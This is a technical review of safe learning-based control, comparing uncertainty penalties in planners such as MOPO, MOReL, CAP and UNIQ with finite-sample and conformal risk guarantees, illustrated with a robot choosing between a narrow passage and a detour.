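# Finite-sample risk guarantees and heuristic uncertainty penalties in safe learning-based control

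## The control loop, its constraints and two ways to use uncertainty

Safe learning-based control is the part of robotics and control engineering that deals with machines that learn from data how they, or things around them, move, and that must stay within set limits, such as a drone not hitting a wall or a reactor not overheating. What these machines learn is never exact, and engineers handle this in two broad ways. One is to apply an uncertainty penalty, which means estimating how uncertain each prediction is and giving lower scores to plans that rely on uncertain ones. The other is to set a cap on the probability that the machine breaks a limit and look for evidence that the cap holds. When the evidence is a stated number of recorded trials, and the bound is valid for exactly that number, the result is a finite-sample guarantee. The two approaches are easy to confuse because they often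 start from the same uncertainty estimate from the same model.

### Planning with a learned model

Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review that covers both control theory and machine learning, build the problem from a system model, a cost and a set of constraints. The state x is the list of quantities that describe the system at one moment, such as position and speed. The action u is the command the controller sends. The system then moves according to

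xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)

where k counts time steps and w is a disturbance that differs from run to run, such as a gust or a slipping wheel. The cost adds up whatever the task should keep low, usually time or energy. The constraints mark out the permitted states.

The control loop is closed because each action changes the state, and the new state determines the next action. An episode is one complete run from a start state to the end of the horizon.

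Engineers rarely know f exactly. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robotic arm. The textbook equations leave out contact with the surroundings, the moments of inertia are only roughly right, and wear changes the arm over time. So engineers record transitions (a state, an action and the state that followed) and fit a function to them, called the learned dynamics model. Sometimes the unknown part lies outside the machine. A self-driving car, for example, needs a learned predictor of where a pedestrian will walk.

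A planner uses the model to choose actions. The usual scheme is model predictive control (MPC), which repeats a short cycle:

1. Measure the present state.
2. Propose many candidate action sequences, each a fixed number of steps long.
3. Run each candidate through the model and add up its predicted cost.
4. Execute the first action of the best candidate and discard the rest.
5. Measure the new state and start again.

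*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) uses this cycle in a method called PETS, which draws new candidates close to earlier ones that scored well. Because every plan starts from a measured state, replanning corrects much of the drift between prediction and reality.

Replanning does not correct everything. As Scampicchio and colleagues note, the plan typically looks ahead over far fewer steps than the task lasts, so a limit that holds in each plan need not hold over the episode. The planner also favours candidates with a low predicted cost, and that prediction can be low because the plan is good or because the model underestimates the cost. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, call this model exploitation and express it as an inequality in which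 the real return is at least the predicted return minus a gap C. Their bound on C grows with the length of the prediction and with the worst mismatch between model and world in the region where the planner uses the model. Because optimisation selects for errors that make plans look better, the errors a robot meets in operation are not a representative sample of the model's errors on its training data.

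### Two kinds of uncertainty, and where the number comes from

A prediction can be wrong for two reasons. The first is aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the world. For example, the same command on the same patch of floor can give a slightly different result each time. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data to determine f, as when the robot has never driven on that floor. More data of the same kind reduces only the epistemic uncertainty.

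The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not firm. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating the two together, notes that "irreducible" noise can shrink once someone measures a further quantity. For example, a floor that seems randomly slippery may stop seeming so when the robot carries a moisture sensor. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) goes further and calls the two-way split too simple for machine learning. Researchers have defined epistemic uncertainty through data density, information gain and variance. These are different quantities, so a statement that "the uncertainty is 0.3" is ambiguous unless it specifies which one is meant.

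Two kinds of model supply most of the numbers in practice. The first is an ensemble, a handful of neural networks trained on the same task. Chua and colleagues gave each network its own data set, drawn with replacement from the recorded transitions and equal to them in size, and found five networks enough in all their experiments. Each network e outputs a mean prediction μₑ and a variance σₑ² for the next state. For a single coordinate the variance of the pooled prediction splits into two parts:

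total variance = average of the σₑ² + variance of the μₑ around their common mean

The average of the σₑ² represents noise in the world. The variance of the means measures how much the networks disagree, which represents a lack of data. Suppose five networks predict that the robot will end up 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m off its path, each with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 m. The disagreement, as a standard deviation, is 0.14 m, and the total is 0.17 m. All three figures (0.10, 0.14 and 0.17 m) are valid measures of uncertainty for the same prediction, and the right one to use depends on the purpose. *Mind the Uncertainty* (2023) describes a planner that computes the two parts separately and adds a bonus for exploring where the networks disagree, but it recommends the full predicted distribution for the safety term. That seems correct, because a collision does the same damage whether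 noise or a lack of data caused it.

Disagreement only compares the networks with one another, so five networks that share a flaw will agree closely on a wrong answer. Frauenknecht and colleagues therefore treat disagreement as a proxy for model error, and a good one only if the networks have enough capacity to represent the real dynamics. Chua and colleagues warn that the noise estimates can be unreliable too, because a network's predicted variance takes arbitrary values on inputs unlike its training data.

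The second source is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that places a probability distribution over whole functions. The user picks a kernel k(z, z′), which states how strongly the function's values at two inputs should resemble each other; an input z is a state and an action together. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) follows the common practice of fitting one Gaussian process to each coordinate of the state. With recorded inputs Z, recorded outcomes Y, the matrix K of kernel values between the recorded inputs, and measurement noise of variance σ², the prediction at a new input z has

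mean = k(z, Z) (K + σ²I)⁻¹ Y

variance = k(z, z) − k(z, Z) (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(Z, z)

The variance starts at its prior value k(z, z), and each nearby data point reduces it. With a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and a single measurement, the variance falls to about 0.01 at the measured input and stays near 1 far from it. This variance covers only uncertainty about the function itself, so a prediction of the next state must also include the noise variance.

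The second formula does not contain the observed outcomes Y. For a fixed kernel and noise level, the variance therefore depends only on where the robot has collected data. Outcomes far from the predicted mean do not increase it unless someone refits the kernel's settings, so a Gaussian process with a badly chosen kernel can give low uncertainty even near data that contradict its predictions. Exact computation also grows with the cube of the number of data points, and many kernels are poorly suited to the abrupt changes of contact and impact.

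### A price on uncertainty or a limit on violations

In the two formulations below, J is the expected cost of a plan or policy, and U is the model's estimated uncertainty along the resulting trajectory.

| | Uncertainty penalty | Chance constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | minimise J + λU | minimise J subject to P(violation in the episode) ≤ α |
| What the user sets | λ, the price of one unit of uncertainty | α, the largest acceptable violation probability |
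| What a solution satisfies | no other plan has a lower combined score | the real system breaks the constraint in at most a fraction α of episodes |

A code listing in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple example of the penalty. The score at each predicted step is the reward, minus 5.0 times a safety cost, minus 1.0 times the variance across the ensemble. Both weights are defaults that the user can change. Raising the variance weight makes the planner more conservative, but the probability of a crash cannot be derived from either value.

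Brunke and colleagues rank safety requirements in three levels. At the highest level, the system always satisfies its constraints; at the middle level, it satisfies them with a stated probability; at the lowest, the controller only "encourages" satisfaction, for instance by penalizing violations. An uncertainty penalty belongs at or below the lowest level because it penalizes uncertainty rather than violations. The levels are also not grades on one scale. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, argues against merging expected cost, hard constraints and chance constraints into one safety score, because each is used to answer a different question.

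Limiting the probability of any violation in the episode is stricter than applying the same limit to each time step separately, as many controllers do. With 100 steps, a 1% violation probability at each, and independence between steps, the chance of at least one violation is 63%. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) criticizes earlier schemes because their step-by-step constraint does not secure the stated safety level for the actual trajectory. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) give each time step a factor of 1 if the state is safe and 0 if it is not, then multiply the factors together. One unsafe state makes the product zero, so its expected value is the probability that the entire episode is safe. The standard way to limit this whole-episode risk with step-by-step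 constraints is to use Boole's inequality, by which the probability that any of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses it to split one limit on the whole plan into separate limits that add up to it. For example, a controller can hold the total risk over 100 steps to 1% by allowing each step 0.01%. This bound is valid however the steps depend on one another, but it often makes the controller too cautious.

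A controller can also meet a chance constraint in ways its user did not intend, because an optimiser will use the violation probability α it is allowed if violations lower the cost. Schmid and colleagues show this with a one-step problem. One action has zero cost and is certainly unsafe; the other has a cost of 1 and is safe half the time. If the user demands 25% safety, the lowest-cost policy picks each action with equal probability, and so deliberately takes the certainly unsafe one in half of all runs. Their simulated delivery robot, which had to reach its target safely with probability 0.6, similarly abandoned the delivery in some runs to save energy and took a long safe route in the others.

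### Why the planner cannot simply solve the second problem

The P in the constraint refers to the real system, so evaluating it for even one policy requires the true dynamics, the true distribution of the disturbances, and a sum over every way the episode could unfold. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) formulates this problem for a car among pedestrians and calls it unattainable. The dynamics and the noise are unknown, and the sum is a high-dimensional integral that would be hard to compute even if they were known. The distribution also depends on the policy, because a pedestrian who would cross in front of a slow car may stay on the kerb when the car accelerates.

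One option is to replace P with the probability the learned model assigns. The problem can then be solved, at least approximately, but the constraint limits the model's probability of a collision, not the real one. Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that a model's predictive distribution reflects assumptions and incomplete knowledge, and nothing guarantees that it matches reality. If the model assigns 1% to a collision that happens in 10% of real episodes, the solver will report that a 2% limit holds. Running the real robot a few hundred times would give an estimate that doesn't depend on the model, but only for the policy that ran, and that estimate could be too low by chance.

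### A passage and a detour

For example, a wheeled robot might have two routes to its goal. The short passage takes 10 seconds and leaves 0.6 m of clearance between the planned path and a wall on one side. The detour takes 14 seconds and has ample clearance throughout. Tracking error is the distance between where the robot should be and where it is. The learned model gives a spread for this error of 0.3 m in the passage and 0.05 m on the detour.

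A violation occurs when the tracking error towards the wall exceeds the clearance. Errors in the other direction do no harm, and one touch is enough for a violation, so only the largest error towards the wall during the episode matters. In the passage, the chance constraint therefore limits the probability that this error exceeds 0.6 m. The 0.3 m figure could represent ensemble disagreement, noise or both, over a single step or the whole passage. Under any of these readings it is a typical size, whereas the constraint concerns rare, large errors.

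Some evidence suggests that the gap matters in practice. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) simulated a robot with a laser range sensor in a 10 m by 10 m arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, and added λ times the ensemble's disagreement to the planner's cost. Over 200 episodes per setting, the robot collided in 26% with λ = 0, 30% with λ = 1 and 34% with λ = 5. If the settings are treated as independent samples, 26% and 34% are less than two standard errors apart, so the rise could be partly due to chance, but there is little sign of the intended fall. Disagreement was high where the next state was hard to predict, which was mostly away from the obstacles, and its correlation with closeness to a collision was below 0.15. Wang limits the finding to settings where the robot sees only part of its surroundings and the costs jump, and reports that such penalties behave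 more sensibly when the state is fully visible and the dynamics are smooth.

The robot at the mouth of the passage has a reported spread of 0.3 m and is 0.6 m from a wall. What must be true before we can use an uncertainty number to infer anything about how often the robot will hit the wall?

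## Uncertainty penalties in a planner's cost

A planner with an uncertainty penalty uses the spread of its model's predictions only to rank plans. The spread should be larger where the model is worse, but it need not match any frequency of collisions. This makes a penalty easy to build from whatever model the planner already has.

### From disagreement to a score

With an ensemble as the model, the planner scores each candidate action sequence in four steps:

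1. Start at the measured state and give the first action to every network.
2. Collect one predicted next state from each network and measure how far apart they lie, for example by their variance or by the largest distance between any two of them.
3. Move the simulated robot to a new state, such as the average of the predictions, and repeat with the next action until the sequence ends.
4. Add up the predicted rewards and subtract λ times the total spread.

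The planner then picks the candidate with the highest score. A planner that minimises cost adds the term instead of subtracting it.

Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the penalized reward for one step as r − λu, where u is the estimated uncertainty and λ is its weight. The simplest case is the textbook listing described earlier, which weights the ensemble variance by 1.0 and the safety cost by 5.0. For a step with a reward of 1, a safety cost of 0.1 and the five networks' variance of 0.02 m² from the earlier example, the score is 1 − 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.48, so the uncertainty barely affects it. If the engineer records positions in centimetres, the variance of the same predictions is 200 cm², and the score of −199.5 comes almost entirely from the uncertainty penalty.

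A default weight of 1.0 therefore has no definite meaning until someone fixes the units of the state and the scale of the reward. Dividing each coordinate by its spread in the training data removes the units but makes the penalty depend on the data set. If u is the largest distance between any two of the ensemble's predictions, adding a sixth network can also increase u, but never reduce it, even though the robot and the floor are the same.

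### Pricing the passage and the detour

In the example with the two routes, let the planner minimise travel time in seconds plus λ times the spread in metres:

passage: 10 + 0.3λ

detour: 14 + 0.05λ

The detour takes 4 seconds longer and has 0.25 m less spread, so the scores are equal at λ = 4/0.25 = 16 seconds per metre. The robot takes the passage when λ is below 16 and the detour when it is above.

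Calculating a collision probability requires further assumptions. Suppose the error towards the wall is Gaussian with mean zero. If its true spread is the reported 0.3 m, the 0.6 m of clearance is two standard deviations, and the robot hits the wall in 2.3% of runs through the passage. If the true spread is 0.6 m, the clearance is only one standard deviation, and the robot hits the wall in 15.9% of runs. The score is the same in both cases because it depends on the reported spread, not the true one.

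The reverse can also happen. If someone doubles the weight on time to get faster trips, the routes cost 20 + 0.3λ and 28 + 0.05λ, and the value of λ at which the robot switches routes moves to 32. At λ = 20, the robot used to take the detour but now takes the passage, although the risk in the passage has not changed.

The score does not include the distance to the wall. For Gaussian errors with a true spread of 0.3 m, the collision probability is 0.1% when the wall is 0.9 m away and 15.9% when it is 0.3 m away, but the penalty is 0.3λ in both cases. A 5% limit on collision probability would allow the first case and rule out the second. With 0.6 m of clearance, the limit would allow the passage only if the true spread were below about 0.36 m, regardless of how much time the passage saves.

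If the errors are not Gaussian, even a correct standard deviation doesn't determine how likely a large error is. Cantelli's inequality limits how often a quantity can lie far above its mean. Under this limit, an error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 m can reach 0.6 m with any probability up to 20%. A fixed multiple of a Gaussian process's standard deviation has the same weakness unless a theorem supplies the multiplier.

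### What MOPO's theorem assumes

Some penalties come with a theorem. One appears in *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020), which addresses offline reinforcement learning, where a computer learns a policy from a fixed set of recorded transitions and cannot try anything out on the real system. The algorithm trains the policy inside the learned model, on the penalized reward r − λu. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ and γ is slightly below 1.

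The proof starts from a single state and action. The model and the real system each give a distribution over the next state, and the two distributions imply different average values for what follows, where the value of a state is the return the policy would really collect from there. Summing those differences along the path the policy takes in the model, with later steps discounted, and multiplying by γ gives exactly the gap between the predicted return and the real one. Each difference is at most c times a distance between the two distributions, where c reflects how large the values can get. If u is at least as large as that distance everywhere, subtracting γcu at each step takes away at least as much as the model can have added by mistake. So with λ = γc,

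real return ≥ return computed in the model with r − λu

The inequality needs three premises.

1. Rewards are bounded, with |r| ≤ r_max. Then c = r_max/(1 − γ), and the distance is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event.
2. The reward function is known. If the model learns the reward as well, u must also cover the errors in it.
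3. For every state and action, u is at least the distance between the model's distribution and the real one.

Engineers usually write the reward themselves, so the first two conditions are rarely a problem. The third is a problem because checking it would require knowing the real dynamics at every state and action, including those far from any data.

The theorem also determines the value of λ, which is 99 when r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99. Doubling the rewards doubles λ, just as doubling the weight on time doubled the switching point between the two routes.

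A second result is that, if the optimiser finds the best policy in the penalized model, that policy's real return is at least the return of any other policy minus 2λ times the discounted total of u along the other policy's path. With the numbers above, an average u of 0.01 per step gives a discounted total of 1, which makes the subtracted term 198. All possible returns lie between −100 and 100, so the guarantee can be very weak.

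Both results concern return averaged over runs. Time saved in most runs can offset a collision in a few, so the guaranteed return can be high even when the probability of a violation is unacceptable. The bound would limit violations only if the reward measured violations and nothing else.

The algorithm that Yu and colleagues ran has not been shown to meet the third premise. They set u to the largest predicted standard deviation among the networks, and they state that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees". *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) classes the estimator, which does not measure disagreement among the networks, as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. Chua and colleagues found such estimates unreliable away from the training data. Because u may misestimate the error, Yu and colleagues let the user choose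 λ, and they advise raising it if u is too small and lowering it if u is too large.

In their tests, the penalized algorithm still had a higher average score than the same kind of algorithm without a penalty on 11 of 12 data sets from D4RL, a benchmark of simulated walking and running robots. The exception was a data set for a one-legged hopper that included expert runs. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, the penalized policy scored 23.7, the unpenalized one 56.0, and plain imitation of the recorded actions 111.9. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that MOPO often fails to recover expert performance that is present in the data, although in theory good uncertainty estimates and a well-tuned λ should give only safe improvements on the recorded behaviour.

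### Hard thresholds

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) replaced the gradual penalty with a sharp cutoff between known and unknown state-action pairs. A pair is known only if the model's distribution there is guaranteed to be within a set tolerance of the real one, again in total variation distance. In the simulated world, an unknown pair sends the robot to an artificial state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every further step.

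Kidambi and colleagues' theorem resembles MOPO's. With κ equal to the largest possible reward, the return in this pessimistic world exceeds the real return by at most an error from the starting states plus 2γr_max/(1 − γ)² times the tolerance. For γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, a tolerance of 0.01 again makes the second term 198. To reduce it to about 2, the model would have to be within 0.0001 of reality at every known pair. They also prove a finite-sample result, again about return. With enough independent runs in the data, the learned policy will, with high probability, do almost as well as the recorded one or better. The number of runs needed depends on an unspecified constant and on the smallest non-zero probabilities in the real system, which users don't know.

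In practice nobody can guarantee the tolerance, so researchers use ensemble disagreement instead. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) computes the average distance between the next states predicted by each pair of networks and labels the state-action pair unknown if the largest of these distances exceeds a threshold. Researchers still use this idea. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls MOReL the canonical method of its type, and *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the boundary between known and unknown pairs but ends the simulated run there with zero further reward instead of a large negative reward.

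A threshold of 0.2 m closes the passage in our example, however much time the passage would save, while a threshold of 0.4 m leaves it open with no penalty. Doubling the weight on time changes neither outcome as long as κ is large enough, so a threshold removes the dependence on the reward's scale. The outcome still depends on the scale of the ensemble's estimates. If the true spread is 0.6 m and the networks report 0.3 m, a threshold of 0.4 m lets the robot through. Yu and colleagues also object that a threshold ends the run at the first uncertain step, whereas a gradual penalty allows a policy to take a few such steps and return to familiar states.

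A planner can use both. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics*, drove a simulated Land Rover over rough ground at a target speed of 30 km/h. They drew one prediction from each of five networks and took the variance U of the five, which combines noise and disagreement. To the ordinary cost they added

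1000 × U, plus 10,000 if U exceeds 0.15

The penalty of 10,000 equals the one for leaving the track, so the planner treats very uncertain ground like a collision. This hybrid was compared with a planner that ignored uncertainty, one with only the gradual term, and a conservative one with only the hard term and its threshold lowered to 0.02.

Without an uncertainty penalty, the vehicle drove over large bumps and eventually overturned. With the gradual term, it avoided some of the bumps but not the largest, where the hybrid made it slow down and take a detour. The highest roll rate in any trial was 2.46 rad/s without a penalty, 2.06 with the gradual term, 1.56 with the hybrid and 1.60 with the conservative planner. Peak roll acceleration was a little higher with the gradual term alone than with no penalty (34.0 against 30.7 rad/s²), and far lower with the hybrid, at 18.4. These are maxima over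 one simulated course. Kim and colleagues chose the weights and thresholds by hand for this vehicle and this ensemble, and the same thresholds would flag different terrain if used with another model.

### A weight that adapts to violations

MOPO and MOReL lower the reward where the model is uncertain. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) introduces CAP, which raises a safety cost instead. Each step has a safety cost separate from the reward, and the expected discounted total of that cost must not exceed a limit C. The planner adds κu to the predicted safety cost at every step, so uncertainty brings a plan closer to the limit.

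The argument applies MOPO's reasoning to cost. If u is at least the model error everywhere and the weight is large enough, any plan whose cost stays within C in the model also stays within C in reality. This bound relates more directly to violations than a bound on return does. If the safety cost is 1 at each step in violation and 0 otherwise, the probability of any violation in an episode of H steps is at most C/γᴴ⁻¹, or about 2.7C for H = 100 and γ = 0.99.

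For problems with a finite number of states |S| and actions |A|, Ma and colleagues prove that a particular u meets the condition with probability at least 1 − δ over the data:

u = √( |S| / (8n) × ln(4|S||A|/δ) )

Here n is the number of times the data contain that state and action. So a penalty can carry a finite-sample guarantee, but it takes a lot of data to make the bound informative. Ma and colleagues' test problem was a grid of 64 squares with four possible moves, and they collected 15,000 transitions over a whole training run, or about 59 for each pair of square and move. With δ = 0.05 that gives u = 1.16, which is uninformative because the total variation distance it is supposed to bound can never exceed 1. Reducing u to 0.1 would take about 8,000 visits to each pair, or about two million transitions in all. Ma and colleagues call the penalty too conservative and say the planning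 problem may have no solution as a result.

They therefore use κ/√n on the grid and MOPO's heuristic, or ensemble disagreement, on larger problems. The weight κ is no longer fixed by theory. After each episode they update it by

new κ = old κ + a × (observed safety cost − C)

where a is a small step size. Costs above the limit make the planner more cautious and costs below it make the planner bolder.

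In 100 random versions of the grid problem, each with 30 rounds of training, the adaptive weight produced no policy that broke the limit. Fixed weights of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 produced on average 0.7, 2.2 and 6.0 such policies per run, and training without a penalty produced 10.2. The runs used the heuristic penalty rather than the one covered by the theorem, so the adaptive weight's result is evidence for the heuristic, although Ma and colleagues take it as support for their theorem.

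The two larger tests were HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with a speed limit, and Car-Racing, in which the planner sees only images and the car must never skid. Their results were:

| Penalty weight κ | HalfCheetah: return | HalfCheetah: episodes in violation, of 100 | Car-Racing: return | Car-Racing: episodes in violation, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1588 | 80 | 26.9 | 184 |
| 0.1 | 1774 | 70 | 35.4 | 149 |
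| 1 | 1093 | 0 | 6.2 | 30 |
| 10 | −37 | 0 | 1.0 | 52 |
| Adaptive | 1456 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 93 |

The penalty clearly reduced violations in both tasks. The adaptive weight was a good compromise on HalfCheetah, with a third more return than κ = 1 and fewer than two violations. However, a fixed κ of 1 had fewer violations than the adaptive weight in both tasks. On Car-Racing the adaptive weight started at 0.1 and could rise only after the car had skidded, which probably explains part of the difference. A larger penalty was not always safer, since raising κ from 1 to 10 on Car-Racing increased violations from 30 to 52.

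The Car-Racing experiment also shows how strongly the penalty depends on the scale of the ensemble's disagreement. The networks that processed the images disagreed so little that Ma and colleagues multiplied their disagreement by a constant to make it comparable with the other task. They give this constant as 10,000 in the description of the method but 100,000 in the list of settings, so a reader trying to reproduce κ = 1 could be off by a factor of ten.

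### Rescaling the uncertainty with held-out data

One possible remedy is to set the scale from data. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) does this with conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out data to construct a region that contains the next outcome with a chosen probability. UNIQ has no dynamics model and instead learns an ensemble of value functions, each of which estimates the return obtainable from a state. It sets aside 20% of the recorded transitions for calibration and, for each one, computes the mismatch between the value of the state and the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state. Let q be the 90th percentile of these mismatches. UNIQ divides the ensemble's disagreement at every state by q, and a higher result makes the value estimate at that state more pessimistic.

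Averaged over nine D4RL tasks, UNIQ scored 85.2 and IQL, the method it builds on, scored 81.6. Two methods that require more computation scored 89.7 and 92.9. It is unclear how much of UNIQ's gain over IQL comes from the conformal step. In a smaller test on four tasks with one random seed, using a penalty weight of 1.0 throughout, the full method averaged 48.0 and a version without the conformal step averaged 45.2. Choosing the weight separately for each task raised the full method's average to 59.4, but the version without the conformal step was not tuned this way.

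None of this bounds constraint violations, and the tasks had no constraints to violate. The conformal guarantee covers the mismatch on a fresh transition from the same recorded data, but UNIQ divides a different quantity, the disagreement, by q. The guarantee also does not extend to states that only the new policy visits. Upadhyay therefore describes q as a scale factor and not as a guarantee for each state.

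Dividing every uncertainty by one number is also equivalent to changing λ. If q were 0.15 m in the two-route example, the spreads would become 2 and 0.33, and the switch would move from λ = 16 to λ = 2.4. The planner can still make every choice it could before, at a different λ, and the collision probabilities don't change. A weight tuned on one task may carry over better to the next after the division. This benefit was limited here because UNIQ also subtracts a multiple of the raw disagreement, and Upadhyay had to set that multiple to 0 for some tasks and 0.5 for others.

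### Why engineers still use penalties

Penalties are attractive mainly because they add very little computation. The planner already runs the ensemble, so computing the spread of its predictions takes one extra line of arithmetic. Kim and colleagues evaluated all their networks in parallel on a graphics processor, so the time per prediction did not grow with the number of networks, given enough hardware. Penalties also scale to problems where no proof is available, such as planning from images.

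Uncertainty penalties can also work well. On HalfCheetah, a leading model-free method needed a million steps to reach a return of 1591, and it broke the speed limit in 203 episodes along the way. CAP came within 10% of that return after a tenth of the steps, with 1.7 violations. Much of the saving in steps comes from using a dynamics model, but the same planner without a penalty still broke the limit in 80 of its 100 episodes. The methods also work outside simulation. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines a MOPO-style penalty with a model that estimates its own epistemic uncertainty to train policies for real robots from recorded data.

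A penalty is most likely to reduce violations where uncertainty and danger occur in the same places. The two coincided on the rough ground in Kim and colleagues' study, because a large bump both throws the vehicle about and makes its motion hard to predict. The penalty showed no benefit in Wang's arena, where they did not coincide. An engineer can often judge in advance which case a task more closely resembles.

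The strongest argument for an uncertainty penalty may be that it needs no calibration data. A robot that arrives in a new building has no record of its errors there, so the engineer cannot yet justify any claim about its violation rate. But its networks' predictions already differ more on unfamiliar floors than on familiar ones, so slowing down where they differ is sensible at that stage. The engineer can still bound the violation probability later by fixing λ and running the finished controller in fresh test episodes, even if the choice of λ was arbitrary.

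## What a finite-sample guarantee states

Suppose the engineer fixes λ and runs the finished controller through the passage in 500 fresh test episodes. The engineer then claims that, with probability at least 99% over the draw of the 500 episodes, the robot will touch the wall in at most 5% of future episodes, provided that future episodes come from the same distribution as the tests and nobody changes the controller. The claim has six parts, and leaving out any of them changes its meaning.

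| Part | In this example | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Event | any contact with the wall during an episode | the 5% could refer to a single time step |
| Risk level α | 5% | there is no limit to check |
| Source of randomness | start positions, floor conditions and disturbances, in the tests and afterwards | nobody can tell which future episodes the 5% covers |
| Failure probability δ | 1% | the bound may hold only on average over many test sets |
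| Sample size n | 500 episodes | the bound may hold only for an unlimited amount of data |
| Assumptions | independent episodes, same distribution, same controller | users cannot tell when the claim has lapsed |

The risk level α limits how often the robot hits the wall. The failure probability δ limits how often the testing and calculation produce a false bound, for example because the 500 test episodes were unusually easy. If the bound is false, δ does not indicate how far the true risk exceeds 5%. The letters vary between papers. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (Lee, Han and Chung, 2026) uses δ for the risk at one time step and β for the failure probability.

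### One calibration set, or the average over many

Many methods use the data to set a safety margin instead of testing a finished controller. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) describes this as choosing the margin directly from held-out prediction errors. Let D be the calibration data and V the event that a new episode breaks the limit. A marginal guarantee has the form

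P(V) ≤ α, where the probability covers both D and the new episode

and a calibration-conditional guarantee has the form

P_D( P(V | D) ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability, P(V | D), is the risk when the margin is computed from a particular data set D. The marginal form bounds only the average of that risk over all the data sets the engineer might have collected. But the engineer has just one data set, and *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) warns that marginal validity can then give only "limited reassurance".

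The risk for a particular data set can be well above the average risk that a marginal guarantee bounds. Suppose the engineer records the largest tracking error in each of 100 independent episodes and sets the margin at the 96th smallest, which is the conformal choice for a 5% marginal guarantee. The true risk is the probability that a new error exceeds this margin. If the errors have no ties, this risk follows a Beta distribution across data sets. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) covers this result. Here the risk averages 4.95%, so the marginal guarantee holds, but it exceeds 5% for 44% of possible data sets and 10% for 2.4% of them.

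One remedy is to aim for a lower risk. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proves that a conformal method run at the level

α − √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

has a true risk of at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. For α = δ = 5%, this level is positive only with 600 or more calibration points, and with 1,000 the method has to aim for 1.1%. Vovk describes the formula as somewhat crude and also gives a sharper version based on the binomial distribution.

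A calibration-conditional guarantee also implies a marginal one at a slightly higher level. With α = 5% and δ = 1%, the risk is at most 5% for 99% of data sets and at most 100% for the rest, so it averages less than 6%.

Checking a calibration-conditional claim in simulation requires redrawing the calibration data as well, because repeated runs of one calibrated controller test only the inner probability. Lee and colleagues did this for a cruise controller that follows another car. In each of 10,000 trials, they drew a new calibration set, kept it fixed, and measured how often the car stayed safe over the required number of steps. The controller met the required safety level in 99.97% of trials, compared with the 85% that their certificate guaranteed.

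### Risk per step and risk per episode

If the probability of a violation is 1% at each of 50 steps, the probability of at least one violation in an episode, which is the risk the user cares about, can be anywhere from 1% to 50%. It is 1% if all violations fall in the same episodes, as when a robot either touches the wall at every step of an episode or never touches it. If the steps are independent, it is 39.5%. The upper limit of 50% follows from Boole's inequality and is reached when no episode contains more than one violation.

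Lee and colleagues work backwards from the episode. To keep the total risk over H steps at or below α, they limit the risk at each step to

1 − (1 − α)^(1/H)

A 5% risk limit over 50 steps becomes a per-step limit of 0.103%, close to the 0.1% from dividing 5% by 50. The paper also divides the failure probability δ by the number of steps, H, because the certificate must hold at every step. With an overall δ of 5%, the paper's correction, which is the same as Vovk's crude one, then requires about 3.3 million calibration samples. A sharper binomial calculation reduces this to about 6,700, which is still a lot of data for a 5% limit on a short episode.

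The calculation also assumes that the disturbances at different steps are independent. Lee and colleagues treat the acceleration of the car in front as a fresh random draw at every step. In traffic, a driver who is braking now will probably still be braking a tenth of a second later, so a controller calibrated this way could meet several bad steps in a row, an event to which the formula assigns a very low probability.

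### The controller that always fails in snow

Suppose a delivery robot crashes in every episode with snow and in no others, and that it snows in 5% of episodes. Its violation probability is 5%, so it satisfies a 5% marginal guarantee. It also satisfies a 5% calibration-conditional guarantee, which fixes the calibration data but still averages over the weather. Both guarantees hold even though the probability of a crash in snow is 100%.

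*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example in which a doctor's 95% prediction intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients to reach 95% overall.

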